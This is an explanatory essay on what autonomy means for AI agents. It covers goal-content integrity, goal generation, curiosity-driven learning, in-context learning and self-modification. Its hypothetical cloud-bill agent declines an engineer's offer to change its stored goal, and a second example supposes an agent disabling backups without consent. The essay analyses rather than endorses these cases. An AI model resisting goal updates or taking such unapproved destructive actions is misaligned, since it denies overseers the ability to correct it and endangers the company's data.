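Suppose the cloud-bill agent's final goal is a bill of no more than $40,000, and an engineer offers to raise the stored figure to $45,000. The agent predicts that with the old figure it will sign the contract and delete the snapshots, and the bill will be $40,000. With the new figure, it would only sign the contract, and the bill would be $44,000. Both results would satisfy the new goal, but the agent still has the old goal when it decides. Only the $40,000 bill meets that goal, so the agent declines the offer.

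Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, concluded that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions, the formulas that score how good each outcome is. He called this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the same tendency "goal-content integrity" and restricted it to final goals, because an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more.

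Neither of them claimed that the tendency has no exceptions. Bostrom lists four kinds of case in which an agent might change its own final goals:

- **Signalling to others.** An agent that others don't trust may miss out on profitable deals. It could adopt the keeping of its promises as a final goal and let its partners verify that it has done so.
- **The preferences of others.** Other agents may care what its goals are, and it may want to please or frustrate them.
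- **Preferences about its own goals.** It may have the final goal of becoming an agent that is motivated by compassion, for example.
- **Storage costs.** If part of its utility function is expensive to store and will almost never affect a decision, it may delete that part.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, discuss signalling and suggest that agents in highly competitive environments might converge on nearly the same utility function, one suited to influencing other agents. In all these cases the agent still judges the change by the goals it already has, and approves it. The exceptions therefore show that "never" is too strong, but they don't undermine the second step of the argument.

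Other objections concern how well the argument describes real systems. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to Totschnig, the computer scientist Dennis (2020) points out that an agent would need a perfect model of the world to be sure of avoiding every action that alters its goal. No such model can exist, since it would have to be as complex as the world itself. An agent might therefore change its goal by mistake, though such an accident is hardly an example of giving oneself the law. Dennis also notes that a system with limited time may take the first good-enough option instead of searching for the best one. Such a system might accept a change of goal that a strict maximiser would reject.

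The argument is also simplest when an agent has a single goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) observes that self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set. The same reasoning applies to preserving a goal. If the cloud-bill agent wants the bill to be $40,000 and also wants to follow the finance department's decisions, resisting the department's new figure would serve the first goal and defeat the second. Designers may be able to use this, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to construct goals that give an agent no incentive to prevent updates to them.

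It is also unclear whether current language models have a final goal to protect. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) describes them as taking their objectives from the latest prompt. A harness can make a goal such as "$40,000" last by repeating it to the model at every step, but an engineer can then change the goal by editing one line. Models may still have lasting preferences from training, and the argument might apply to those.

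### Totschnig's reply

Totschnig first considers two objections to the finality argument that he thinks fail. The first is that people sometimes change their ultimate goals, so machines could too. Defenders of the argument answer that evolution left humans with muddled motives, and that people who seem to change their final goal never had a well-defined one. The second objection is that reconsidering one's goals is a mark of intelligence. The machine in Bostrom's best-known example, which turns the whole universe into paper clips, seems too foolish to be intelligent. Defenders answer that this judgement projects human attitudes onto a different kind of mind.

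His own objection is that the finality argument treats an agent's goal as separate from its understanding of the world. He argues that the goal depends on this understanding in two ways.

First, the agent has to interpret its goal. Following the philosopher Steve Petersen, Totschnig asks whether an object still counts as a paper clip once the machine has used up all the paper and all the people who might have clipped it. An agent that decides it doesn't will stop well short of converting the universe into paper clips. More precise wording wouldn't remove the problem, because technical terms also rest on theories that may turn out to be wrong. The definition of a metre, for instance, refers to light, vacuum and the second. A modern engineer given an old instruction about "phlogiston", a substance chemists once believed was released in burning, would have to decide whether to drop the task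 or work out what its author would have wanted.

A similar question could arise with the cloud bill. Suppose the provider starts accepting payment in advance. If "bill" means the monthly invoice, the agent could pay $120,000 in January and receive a $0 invoice in February. If it means the cost of the service, paying early saves nothing. The agent's reading of the same instruction determines what result it pursues.

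Totschnig counts this kind of reinterpretation as full autonomy for all practical purposes, because the principal can't predict how a learning agent will come to understand the words of its goal. That unpredictability is a good reason to doubt that careful wording guarantees control. But an agent that works out what its instruction means isn't choosing a law for itself. If it were, anyone who carried out a vague order would have full autonomy, and the term would no longer distinguish Kant's capacity from the freedom to interpret an order.

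The second way concerns the goal's validity. Totschnig argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are, including that a goal has authority only if some value supports it. It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid in light of the values it recognised. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the individual will, but Totschnig expects that such a machine would change its original goal on any of these views. In his opinion, this leaves no reason to fear the paper-clip machine or to hope for a superhuman servant that stays under human control.

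Totschnig considers this argument incontrovertible, but it assumes that understanding changes motivation. A person can learn that her craving for sugar is a leftover of evolution, with no further justification, and still crave sugar. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that an agent's intelligence, whether low or high, places almost no limit on what its final goal can be. He argues that this could be true even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully comprehends them, because an agent might plan superbly and still be unable to comprehend them. But his thesis is easier to defend because he defines intelligence as skill in prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. If intelligence also includes judging which goals are worth having, as Totschnig believes, intelligence and final goals can't vary so independently.

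Dennis doubts that having a fixed highest aim should disqualify an agent from full autonomy. An agent might make paper clips until there are enough, then turn to something else because its higher aim is to serve humanity. It adopts and drops goals as circumstances change, and many people would call it fully autonomous, even though its highest aim never changes. Dennis also notes that some of the values Totschnig has in mind would be fixed once the agent acquired them, so values could still limit a fully autonomous agent's options. Segerdahl (2022) questions the whole discussion, which he thinks follows a norm of projecting human self-images onto future AI.

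### Goals from motivations

Computer scientists have also defined autonomy as an agent's ability to generate its own goals. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, derive such goals from motivations, which are lasting preferences that don't specify any particular result. Greed is a motivation, and robbing a bank is a goal that greed may produce. They represent each motivation by three items:

⟨m, v, b⟩

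Here *m* is the kind of motivation, *v* is its strength, and *b* is true if the strength is fixed and false if it varies. The agent searches a store of known goals for those that would do most to satisfy its motivations.

Suppose engineers give the cloud-bill agent a motivation called thrift. Its strength rises by one for every $1,000 of the monthly bill above $42,000, and the agent acts once the strength passes 5. When the bill reaches $50,000, the motivation is ⟨thrift, 8, false⟩. The agent's store contains two relevant goals. A bill of $45,000 would reduce the strength to 3, and a bill of $40,000 would reduce it to zero. The agent adopts the second goal and begins to plan, although nobody has asked it to cut the bill.

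Luck and colleagues call an agent autonomous only if it produces goals from its own motivations. They define an agent as anything that serves a goal, including a goal that another agent has given it. If every agent received its goals from another, the chain would have no beginning, so it has to start with agents that produce goals from motivations.

Their classification oddly puts an agent that chooses only its means in the same class as a knife. A knife becomes an agent when someone uses it to cut a steak, since it then serves that person's goal. The original cloud-bill agent, without the thrift motivation, also serves a goal that came from someone else, even if it invents every step of its plan. Luck and colleagues accept this kind of grouping and say that they don't want to distinguish arbitrarily between knives and robots. But a company deciding how closely to supervise its tools needs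 that distinction.

The thrifty agent counts as autonomous, even though engineers wrote its motivation, the rule that sets the motivation's strength and the threshold for action. Luck and colleagues treat motivations as innate and as a way for designers to guide an agent from within. This account explains where an agent's goals come from, but it doesn't meet Kant's standard, because the agent didn't choose the motivations that produce them.

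*Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) equates autonomy with being "autotelic". An autotelic agent sets its own goals and learns to achieve them from its own learning signals. An autotelic robot might set itself the goal of placing one block on another, practise until it succeeds, and then try a taller stack. The idea is modelled on children at play, who tend to choose tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard.

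Sigaud and colleagues began with a more radical definition, in which a "truly autonomous" agent decides what to do entirely on its own, without regard for anybody's needs or expectations. They rejected it because such an agent would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They proposed instead that a teacher should be able to influence which goals an autotelic agent picks, as adults do when they guide a child's play.

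This definition combines setting goals and learning, which can occur separately. The cloud-bill agent sets itself a goal but learns nothing. A robot can also learn by practising only the exercises its teacher assigns, without setting any goals itself. A system that isn't autotelic might therefore lack either property or both.

### Independence and reasons

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) reject the idea that autonomy is independence, whether in goals or only in means. They imagine a pupil who answers that 2 + 2 is 5 and defends this as his autonomous choice. He is independent of his teacher, but he has misunderstood autonomy, because an autonomous choice needs a rational basis.

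In one example, a home-care robot with the task of preparing dinner puts its owner's cat in the microwave. The robot found this means itself, but its owner chose the goal.

Hooker and Kim define an autonomous action as behaviour that can be explained both by physical causes and by reasons we can plausibly attribute to the agent. Holding one's breath to stop the hiccups meets this definition, but a hiccup doesn't because it has only physical causes. The reasons don't need to be good, but they must be coherent enough to explain the action. Hooker and Kim then argue that ethical principles are simply conditions for coherence, so an unethical action can't be autonomous.

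One of these conditions, the generalisation principle, is that an agent must be able to believe its reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. Lying whenever it is convenient fails this test, because if everyone did it, nobody would believe the lies and they would achieve nothing.

The principle doesn't exclude the most harmful plan for lowering the cloud bill, which is to switch off the backups. If every agent that wanted to lower a bill did this, the bills would still fall. A second principle is more useful here because it forbids any plan that the agent is rationally required to believe would interfere with another agent's plans, unless the other agent has given informed consent. The company plans to restore its data from the backups if a disk fails, so an agent that knows this can't switch them off without the company's consent. An agent that had no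 way of knowing this could switch them off without breaking the principle, though the data would be just as exposed.

It can also be hard to establish what an agent's reason is. Hooker and Kim discuss a self-driving ambulance whose designer wrote a separate rule for using the siren on each non-emergency route at each hour of the day. Each rule passes the generalisation test because it applies so rarely. The general policy behind the rules, to use the siren whenever it saves time, fails because other drivers would learn to ignore ambulances. Hooker and Kim say the general policy is the true reason, so the test must be applied to it. With a large neural network, people may be unable to tell which description of its reason is true.

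On Hooker and Kim's account, an agent that knew about the company's recovery plan and still switched off the backups would not have acted autonomously. But nobody else chose to switch them off, and an investigator would need some way to record this. The investigator could use the term "autonomy of means" without implying that the choice was rational or ethical. Hooker and Kim's argument is better understood as an account of what a good choice of means requires.

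### Conditions for a self-governing machine

In *Autonomy*, Wheeler asks what a machine would need before its own goals could diverge radically from those of humans. He understands self-governance as control over oneself, which doesn't require control over everything that affects one's actions. A skilled footballer can't control the wind, but she can allow for it, or even use it, when she takes a free kick.

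Wheeler starts with three conditions from the philosopher Margaret Boden, each of which a machine can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- The agent's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour.
- These mechanisms arise within the agent and don't come from an outside designer. Wheeler illustrates this with a flock of birds, which keeps its form although no bird directs it.
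- The agent can reflect on these mechanisms and change them.

Wheeler thinks that a machine could score highly on all three and still lack full autonomy, because it would also have to form its own life-plan and revise it in light of experience. It would need "pro-attitudes" (beliefs, desires and values that reflect what it approves of or prefers) and the ability to add new ones. He suggests that Bayesian inference, a standard method for updating the probability of a belief when new evidence arrives, might provide the mechanism.

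The method is easier to apply to beliefs than to desires. An invoice can show the agent that the contract saves $6,000 a month, but it's less clear what evidence could show that saving money matters. Wheeler acknowledges other unsolved problems, including what would make a life-plan the agent's own and whether forming one requires consciousness.

Boden's first condition concerns learning and the third concerns self-modification, so her conditions also measure something other than the choice of means. The simple route planner would score close to zero on all three, although it chooses among many routes without help. Wheeler has a milder notion of autonomy for such cases, in which a system governs itself to the extent that people have given it control in its area of work. Self-driving cars and autonomous weapons qualify, and he regards them as arguably the more pressing concern.

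### When a means becomes a goal

Choosing means is also hard to separate from choosing goals, because most means are themselves goals. When the cloud-bill agent decides to sign the contract, it acquires the subgoal of getting the finance director's signature, which leads to further subgoals.

| Result wanted | What it is for | Who decided on it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower costs across the company | Staying profitable | The directors |
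| A cloud bill of $40,000 | Lower costs | The company, in its instruction |
| A one-year contract | $6,000 off the bill | The agent |
| The finance director's signature | The contract | The agent |
| A one-page summary for her to read | The signature | The agent |

*Instrumental succession* defines instrumental goals as sub-goals or intermediate milestones on the way to a final goal, and the last three rows fit this definition. The agent set these three goals itself. If generating goals were enough for the stronger kind of autonomy, almost any program that plans would qualify, including the General Problem Solver, which turned every missing precondition into a subgoal.

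Totschnig and Bostrom avoid this result by considering only final goals, but it isn't always clear where a chain of goals ends. The $40,000 bill isn't a final goal for the company, which wants it to lower its costs. Systems that revise their own objectives don't remove the problem either. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* uses the term "synthetic teleology" for an engineered capacity to represent, pursue and revise goals. In its equations, a function *f* computes the next goal from the present goal, the state of the world, the gap between the two, and constraints such as user preferences and the institution's own goals. The goal changes, but *f*, which the system didn't choose, stays the same.

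It is more practical to draw the line between goals and means at the principal's instruction. Relative to the company's instruction, the $40,000 bill is the goal, and whatever the agent adopts to reach it is a means. If the agent asks a second agent to obtain the signature, it becomes that agent's principal, and the signature is the second agent's goal while remaining a means relative to the company's instruction. This follows from Castelfranchi's view that autonomy is a relation.

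An agent's behaviour when circumstances change can indicate whether something is still a means. Suppose the provider withdraws its discount. The contract no longer lowers the bill, so an agent that sought the signature only as a means should stop asking for it once it has this information. If it keeps asking, the signature may have become a goal separate from the company's instruction. A software fault could cause the same behaviour, so the test provides evidence but not proof.

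A drawback of drawing the line here is that, when instructions are vague, autonomy of means can include much of what most people would call setting goals. If the company says only "keep our cloud costs under control", the agent has to choose the target itself, and the $40,000 figure becomes a means. With an instruction as broad as "do something useful for the company", nearly every ordinary business goal would be a means. The agent has autonomy of goals only when it pursues something that doesn't serve its instruction at all, or replaces the instruction with another.

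### What the weaker definition makes possible

Observers can often apply the weaker definition using ordinary records of the instruction, the steps the agent took, and anyone who intervened in its decisions. To apply Totschnig's definition, they would have to know the agent's final goal and whether the agent could change it, and behaviour may not reveal either. For example, one agent's final goal might be a low cloud bill, and another's might be obedience to the company. As long as the company keeps asking for $40,000, the two could take exactly the same steps every month.

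The weaker definition also distinguishes between systems that exist now. Yamada writes that many current systems can select the best means to a given objective but can't set their own goals. If that is right, and autonomy requires a system to set its own goals, then neither a route planner nor an agent that writes programs, negotiates with suppliers and works unattended for days would count as autonomous. Luck and colleagues, who prefer the stronger definition, regard autonomy in this sense as absolute, since an agent either can generate its own goals or can't. They concede that independence from others is a useful practical approximation because it allows for degrees.

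## How does learning without human direction differ from choosing means?

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the standard AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. This definition does not depend on who chooses the means or the goal. The negative wording given earlier, about reliance on a designer's prior knowledge, comes from a later edition of the chapter, which contrasts that knowledge with the agent's own percepts, or the inputs it receives from its environment. Russell and Norvig noted in 1995 that engineers also used "autonomous" for vehicles that no human was directly controlling, and that their own meaning was stronger.

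### Why learning seemed essential

The definition is appealing partly because it lets us credit intelligence to the right party. Suppose a clockmaker knew that a clock's owner would fly from California to Australia on a certain day, and built in a mechanism to move the hands at the right moment. The clock would show the correct time, but Russell and Norvig say the intelligence seems to belong to the maker.

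They also thought that learning was good engineering, because an agent that runs on built-in assumptions fails when one of them is false. A dung beetle plugs its nest with a ball of dung. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle continues and makes the same plugging movements without it. The later edition adds the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes in to check that all is well, and then drags the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, and it will do this dozens of times because it can't learn that its plan is failing.

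A learning agent can make up for its designer's mistakes, so one design can succeed in many environments. Russell and Norvig expected such an agent to start with some knowledge, because without knowledge or experience it could only act at random.

Their definition is still influential. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a review of 21 peer-reviewed articles, found that many writers on agentic AI rely on a version of it that contrasts the designer's knowledge with the agent's "own percepts and learning processes". The review lists autonomy and learning capability as separate attributes of these systems, but its description of autonomy includes the ability to learn, and 13 of the 15 articles it cites for autonomy also appear under learning capability. Yet the route planner and the spam filter described earlier each have only one of the two properties.

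### A fixed planner and a learning inspector

A program might plan savings on cloud bills without its code or settings ever changing. In January it reads an account with four possible measures and picks one of 16 plans. In April it reads another company's account with 20 measures, which allow 1,048,576 combinations, and finds a plan that nobody, including its programmers, had thought of.

It isn't obvious how much autonomy the planner has under the textbook definition. It relies on percepts, since a different account leads to a different plan. But Russell and Norvig also discuss an agent that looks up every action in a table, indexed by everything it has perceived so far. This agent relies on percepts too, and they say it has no autonomy because the calculation of the best actions is entirely built in. The planner's search procedure is just as built in, so by the same reasoning it would have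 no autonomy either.

The two programs differ greatly in autonomy of means. Whoever wrote the table has already chosen the action for every situation, which for chess would take about 35¹⁰⁰ entries. The planner's programmers chose only how to search and never saw the April account. But the textbook definition identifies a weakness in the planner. If the planner overestimates what shrinking the servers will save, it will repeat the mistake every quarter, much like the wasp.

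Russell and Norvig also mention a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt and can only accept or reject them. Suppose engineers add a training procedure that adjusts the robot's parameters using the faulty parts customers send back. After five years, its decisions depend almost entirely on those returns rather than its original settings, so it is highly autonomous under the textbook definition. Yet, like the spam filter, it can only sort things into two groups. It can't slow the belt, ask for better lighting or tell the supplier that a mould is wearing out.

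This robot also doesn't direct its own learning. The engineers decided that it should learn from returned parts, how the training procedure would use them, and when to run that procedure. Autonomous learning, in which the system decides what to learn from, when and how, requires more than the textbook definition does.

### Rewards that the learner generates

Researchers have approached autonomous learning in several ways. In developmental robotics, they try to build robots that acquire skills in stages, as children do. In continual learning, they study how a system can keep learning new tasks without losing what it learned before. In work on intrinsic motivation, they design systems that generate their own rewards, so the systems can learn when nobody is scoring their performance. This work includes autotelic agents, which set their own practice goals.

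Intrinsic rewards address a problem in reinforcement learning, the method in which a system tries actions and adjusts its parameters to obtain more reward. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, a system that acts at random may never reach it and so never learns anything. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, added a reward for curiosity:

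r = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here *s′* is the state of the world after the agent's latest action, and φ(*s′*) (phi) is a list of numbers describing its relevant features. The version with a hat, φ̂(*s′*), is the list that the agent's world model predicted before the agent acted. A world model is the part of the system that predicts the next state from the present state and the action. The double bars denote the distance between the two lists, and η (eta) is a positive number that scales the reward. The agent therefore gets a larger reward when the result of its action differs more from the prediction.

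Suppose η is 1 and a robot pushes a ball for the first time. Its world model predicts the features (3, 1), but the result is (3, 5). The squared error is 16, and the reward is half that, 8. After some practice the model predicts (3, 4), and the same push gives a reward of only 0.5. The world model learns to reduce its errors while the agent looks for actions that increase them, so the agent moves on from what the model can already predict.

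A known problem with the formula is that an agent in front of a television showing white noise could never predict the next picture, so it would keep earning rewards for watching. Pathak and colleagues dealt with this by taking the features from a network trained to infer, from two successive states, which action the agent had taken in between. Noise on a screen doesn't help with that task, so training does not push the network to represent it.

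The researchers tested the method in two video games. In a version of *Doom*, the agent had to find a vest in a map of nine rooms and received a reward only when it found it. From a starting point 270 steps away, the curious agent learned to reach the vest every time, while the same learning algorithm without curiosity never did. The curious agent still succeeded when white noise covered 40% of the picture, but a version that tried to predict every pixel did much worse. From 350 steps away, the curious agent reached the vest in 66% of its runs, and the other two agents never reached it. The 66% is a rough figure because the researchers plotted only three runs of each algorithm.

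With curiosity as its only reward, the agent learned to cross more than 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* It also learned to dodge and kill enemies, possibly because dying early kept it from seeing new parts of the game. It got no further because crossing a pit required a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses.

A later part of the experiment separates learning from acting. Pathak and colleagues took the agent they had trained on the first level and ran it on other levels, first with its parameters frozen and then after further training driven by curiosity. The table gives the average distance it covered.

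| Level | Frozen after level 1 | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.9 | 466 |
| 3 | 319.3 | 97.5 |

With its parameters frozen, the agent still chose each action from the 14 available, and on the third level it did better than after further training. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent couldn't get past a certain point on that level. There was nothing new to see before that point, so the curiosity reward fell almost to zero and the agent's behaviour slowly deteriorated. They loosely compare this to boredom.

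The curious agent directs some of its own learning, since its actions determine what data it learns from and its prediction errors provide the reward. But the researchers wrote the reward formula, chose the games and decided when training would stop. The experiment also shows that an agent that learns by trying things out needs some freedom over what it tries, whereas an agent with frozen parameters can choose its actions without learning from them.

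### Observation, action and a controller

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes a way for AI to learn autonomously. It begins by contrasting children with AI models, which "learn essentially nothing" once deployed. A toddler with a new toy may handle it at random, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions, or stop and imagine what the toy could do. The toddler switches between these ways of learning without anyone's help.

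Dupoux and colleagues say that AI developers have "outsourced" learning to human experts. In their account, engineers collect and filter the data, choose an objective for each stage of training and check the results. A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text and later, in a separate stage, learns from people's feedback on its answers. The model does not control the order or timing of these stages. If the world changes after deployment, engineers have to prepare new data and train the model again.

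They want to move this work into the system itself, which would have three parts.

**System A learns by observation.** It finds patterns in what it perceives and learns to predict one part of its input from another. Babies seem to learn this way. At six months they can tell individual monkeys' faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces. Training language models on text is also System A learning. It works well with very large amounts of data, but it cannot select the data it needs next and is poor at distinguishing correlation from causation.

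**System B learns by action.** It pursues a goal and adjusts its behaviour based on the results, as a child does when learning to walk. Reinforcement learning is the main example in AI. It can find solutions that nobody has demonstrated, but it usually needs very many attempts and a well-specified reward.

**System M controls how the other two systems learn.** It receives simple signals about the state of the system, such as recent prediction errors or uncertainty. In response, it switches System A and System B between learning and operating without learning, and determines what data each receives. It can also replay stored experiences to them. Dupoux and colleagues compare this replay to sleep, when the brain blocks most input from the senses and most commands to the muscles while it replays memories.

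Systems A and B can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. System A can give System B a compact description of the world, predictions of what an action will do, and a curiosity reward like the one Pathak and colleagues used. System B can collect the data that System A needs.

A cloud-bill agent built this way would normally learn by reading the account records (System A). If its forecasts for the idle servers kept turning out wrong, System M would register the errors and switch to System B, which might shrink one server for a week to see how the staff react. System M would then send the results back to System A to improve its forecasts. At present, an engineer has to notice the errors, choose the new data and start the training.

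### Two levels of optimisation

Each part of this design needs the others to work before it can learn much itself. System A needs good data from System B, System B needs a good description of the world from System A, and System M needs reliable signals from both. Dupoux and colleagues propose to solve this by imitating evolution. They describe two nested loops, which in simplified form are

inner loop: (A, B)ₙₑₓₜ = Update(M, A, B, environment)

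outer loop: choose the starting A, the starting B and M to minimise the loss *L* over a whole life

The inner loop is a single agent's lifetime. The agent interacts with its environment, and System M controls how Systems A and B change. The outer loop, which corresponds to evolution, runs many such lifetimes, scores each one with a loss function *L*, and uses the scores to adjust the settings that the next agents start with. People would write only the loss function and the environments.

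System M doesn't change during an agent's life. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem extreme, because people acquire new ways of learning at school, but they argue that a fixed controller could support learning from instruction and from imagination. In the notation used earlier, Systems A and B contain the parameters θ, while System M supplies the update rule *U*. The agent would learn throughout its life without altering *U*, so self-modification isn't required even in this design, which is meant to free learning from human direction.

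The outer loop would require a great deal of computation. Each complete life counts as only one data point, so the method might need millions of simulated lives, each with millions of data points of its own.

Dupoux and colleagues offer a "tentative blueprint" and report no experiments with it. Their evidence comes from other people's research. Studies of infants and animals suggest that living things switch between ways of learning, and existing AI programs contain separate pieces of the design. For example, some programs replay the experiences with the largest prediction errors, and others combine a learned world model with planning to play games at a superhuman level. This supports the claim that the pieces can work, but not that they would work together. Dupoux and colleagues think that fully autonomous learning across a broad range of tasks is probably decades away. They suggest comparing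 future systems with people on how many attempts they need to learn a new video game, or how many hours of speech they need to learn a language.

Their claim that deployed models learn essentially nothing describes standard engineering practice, and "essentially" allows for exceptions. They cite several methods from 2025 and 2026 that adjust a model while it is in use, including some for language models and robots. They regard these as minor variations on a rigid system, compared with a child who learns an entire language after birth.

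### Choosing means with frozen parameters

Deployed models that learn nothing may still make many choices about how to reach a goal. Dupoux and colleagues include planning in their survey of ways to reach a goal by action. A planning system searches for a good sequence of actions when it needs one, without having to train a policy beforehand. If it already has an accurate model of how the world will respond, and the world is simple enough, it may not need to learn anything. Dupoux and colleagues also mention language models that write out intermediate reasoning to solve complex tasks. These models can learn in training when to answer quickly and when to carry out a search that takes more computation.

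Agents in 2026 use this ability in practical tasks. Raji and Bashir distinguish a generative model, which can suggest an itinerary for a trip, from an agent, which can also make the bookings and check that they don't clash with the traveller's other plans. An agent doesn't have to learn to fit the description in the governance framework they cite, which Singapore published in January 2026. Under that description, agents usually plan and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that the user has defined.

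Suppose the flight the agent wants is full. The airline's reply becomes part of the history *h*, and the agent may take a train, leave a day earlier or fly from another city. It has changed its plan without consulting anyone, but its parameters are the same. A system that learns nothing can therefore have considerable autonomy of means. Raji and Bashir's example illustrates what agents are for and doesn't measure how reliably they do it, but even an agent that often chose badly would be choosing its own means.

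The example also raises a difficulty, because the agent has found that the flight is full and acts on this for the rest of the session, which some researchers would call learning.

### Learning within a session

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from its input while its parameters stay the same. Suppose the cloud-bill agent shrinks two groups of servers. For the first, it forecast a saving of $1,000 and achieved $600, and for the second, it forecast $2,000 and achieved $1,200. It originally forecast a saving of $3,000 for a third group, but with the first two results in its history, it lowers that forecast to $1,800. If the company starts a new session the next day with an empty history, the same agent forecasts $3,000 again.

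*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls in-context learning a form of learning but not training. The model works out an answer from the examples it is given, but its parameters don't change, and it does not keep what it learned from one call to the next. *Nested Learning* (2025) uses a similarly broad definition, in which a model learns in context if it can adapt to and learn from a given context. On this view, a system learns when experience improves its behaviour, wherever it stores the effect of that experience.

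Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) provide formal support for this view in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. They adapted a standard mathematical theory of how many examples a learner needs to be probably approximately correct, and used it to prove a result about models with frozen parameters. If a model's original training data is a mixture of many hidden tasks, and some further mild assumptions hold, the model can learn those tasks efficiently from examples in its input.

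Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, make a bolder connection. They study transformers, the type of neural network used in most current language models. A transformer contains attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input, and each is followed by a small network with its own weights. Dherin and colleagues prove that adding context to the input has exactly the same effect on the output as leaving the context out and changing those weights. If the attention layer and the weight each involve only one number, the required change is

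ΔW = W · (a_C − a) / a

Here *W* is the weight, *a* is the attention layer's output without the context, and *a_C* is its output with the context. If *W* is 2, *a* is 3 and *a_C* is 4.5, the result with the context is 2 × 4.5 = 9. To get 9 without the context, the weight would have to be 3, and the formula gives the required change as 2 × (4.5 − 3) / 3 = 1. In a real transformer, *W* is a large table of numbers, but the change to it has a simple form called rank one.

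Dherin and colleagues stress that the computer never carries out this change to the parameters. The change describes a different calculation that would have produced the same output, so learning in context still differs from learning by changing parameters. The equivalence also holds for any input, including one with no examples, and for any weights, including those of an untrained network. Such a network has learned nothing, so the equivalence can't by itself show that a model is learning.

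They have a stronger result for a simplified transformer with specially chosen weights. In that model, reading a list of examples is exactly equivalent to taking one step of gradient descent (the usual method of training a neural network) on the task the examples define. This proves that a transformer can have weights that make it learn in this sense, but not that ordinary training produces such weights in a large language model.

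### Reasons to doubt that it is learning

Wies and colleagues conclude, however, that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. The model has already learned many tasks in training, and the examples indicate which one to perform. In the cloud-bill case, the agent would have learned in training that actual savings are often a fixed proportion of the forecast, and the two results would show that this pattern applies. But identifying a familiar pattern can still give an agent new knowledge. Here, the results also show that the proportion is 60%, a fact about this company that wasn't in the training data.

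*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tests how far this ability extends by comparing models with an idealised learner, which would give all the examples equal weight and eventually follow any rule that connected them to their labels. One test uses a task invented for the study, so a model could solve it only by learning a new relationship. The paper finds that models do learn such relationships, but not as the idealised learner would. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu et al., 2025) similarly concludes that models do more than recall memorised text but don't carry out an independent symbolic algorithm.

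The sharpest criticism comes from de Wynter (2025). *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* accepts that in-context learning fits the mathematical definition of learning, and reports a large set of experiments on how well it works. Models had a limited ability to learn unseen tasks. They relied on regularities in the prompt, which made them sensitive to changes in the distribution of the data, and their accuracy varied between formally similar tasks. De Wynter concludes that this isn't a robust mechanism for learning. These results show that models learn poorly in context, but learning to solve only familiar kinds of problems is still learning.

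Knowing how the mechanism works might settle the matter, but researchers don't fully understand it yet. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes several leading hypotheses. In one, training has taught the model a general learning procedure, which it runs on the examples in its input. In a second, complementary view, the model does something like Bayesian inference, using the examples to judge which of many possible functions is likely to apply. The word "learning" fits the first better, while the second is closer to Wies and colleagues' idea of identifying a task. A third hypothesis concerns components called induction heads, which seem to be crucial to the ability.

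### What each answer does to the distinction

If in-context learning counts as learning, the claim that deployed models learn essentially nothing is too strong, and the accurate claim is that their parameters don't change. Counting it as learning also makes learning harder to separate from choosing means in practice. Over a long task, an agent uses the result of each step to choose the next, and an agent that couldn't learn from its history would repeat a failed step, as the sphex wasp does.

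The two properties would still differ, because the company could, as before, use the agent only for its improved forecasts and let somebody else choose the plan. It could also let the agent choose the plan but withhold the results. The agent would then choose freely, but based on a bad forecast.

In-context learning isn't necessarily autonomous, either. An employee who pastes selected past results into the agent's instructions has directed the learning. But if the agent decides to shrink one group of servers first and observe the effect before changing the rest, it has chosen what to learn from. Dupoux and colleagues count selecting one's own training data among the abilities that current systems lack, and say users have to adapt a deployed model through prompting or further training. An agent that runs its own trial does a little of this itself, although it loses the result at the end of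 the session unless its harness saves it. The trial is also one of the agent's means, since it is a step towards the $40,000 bill.

If in-context learning doesn't count as learning, the boundary is easier to find. Learning then happens only when parameters change, so an agent with frozen parameters can choose its means but can't learn. Engineers can check whether an agent has learned by comparing its parameters before and after a task. The drawback is that two agents could behave identically and still be classified differently. One might be trained overnight on last quarter's results, while the other reads them at the start of every session. Both would forecast $1,800 for the third group of servers, but only the first would have learned.

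## How does self-modification differ, and can it be one of the means?

Computer scientists who study self-modification have mostly asked when an agent with a given goal would gain from rewriting its own code, parameters or stored goal. In a separate tradition from biology, a system is autonomous if it builds and maintains itself, whether or not anyone has given it a goal.

### Rewriting only after a proof

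*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite would help. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

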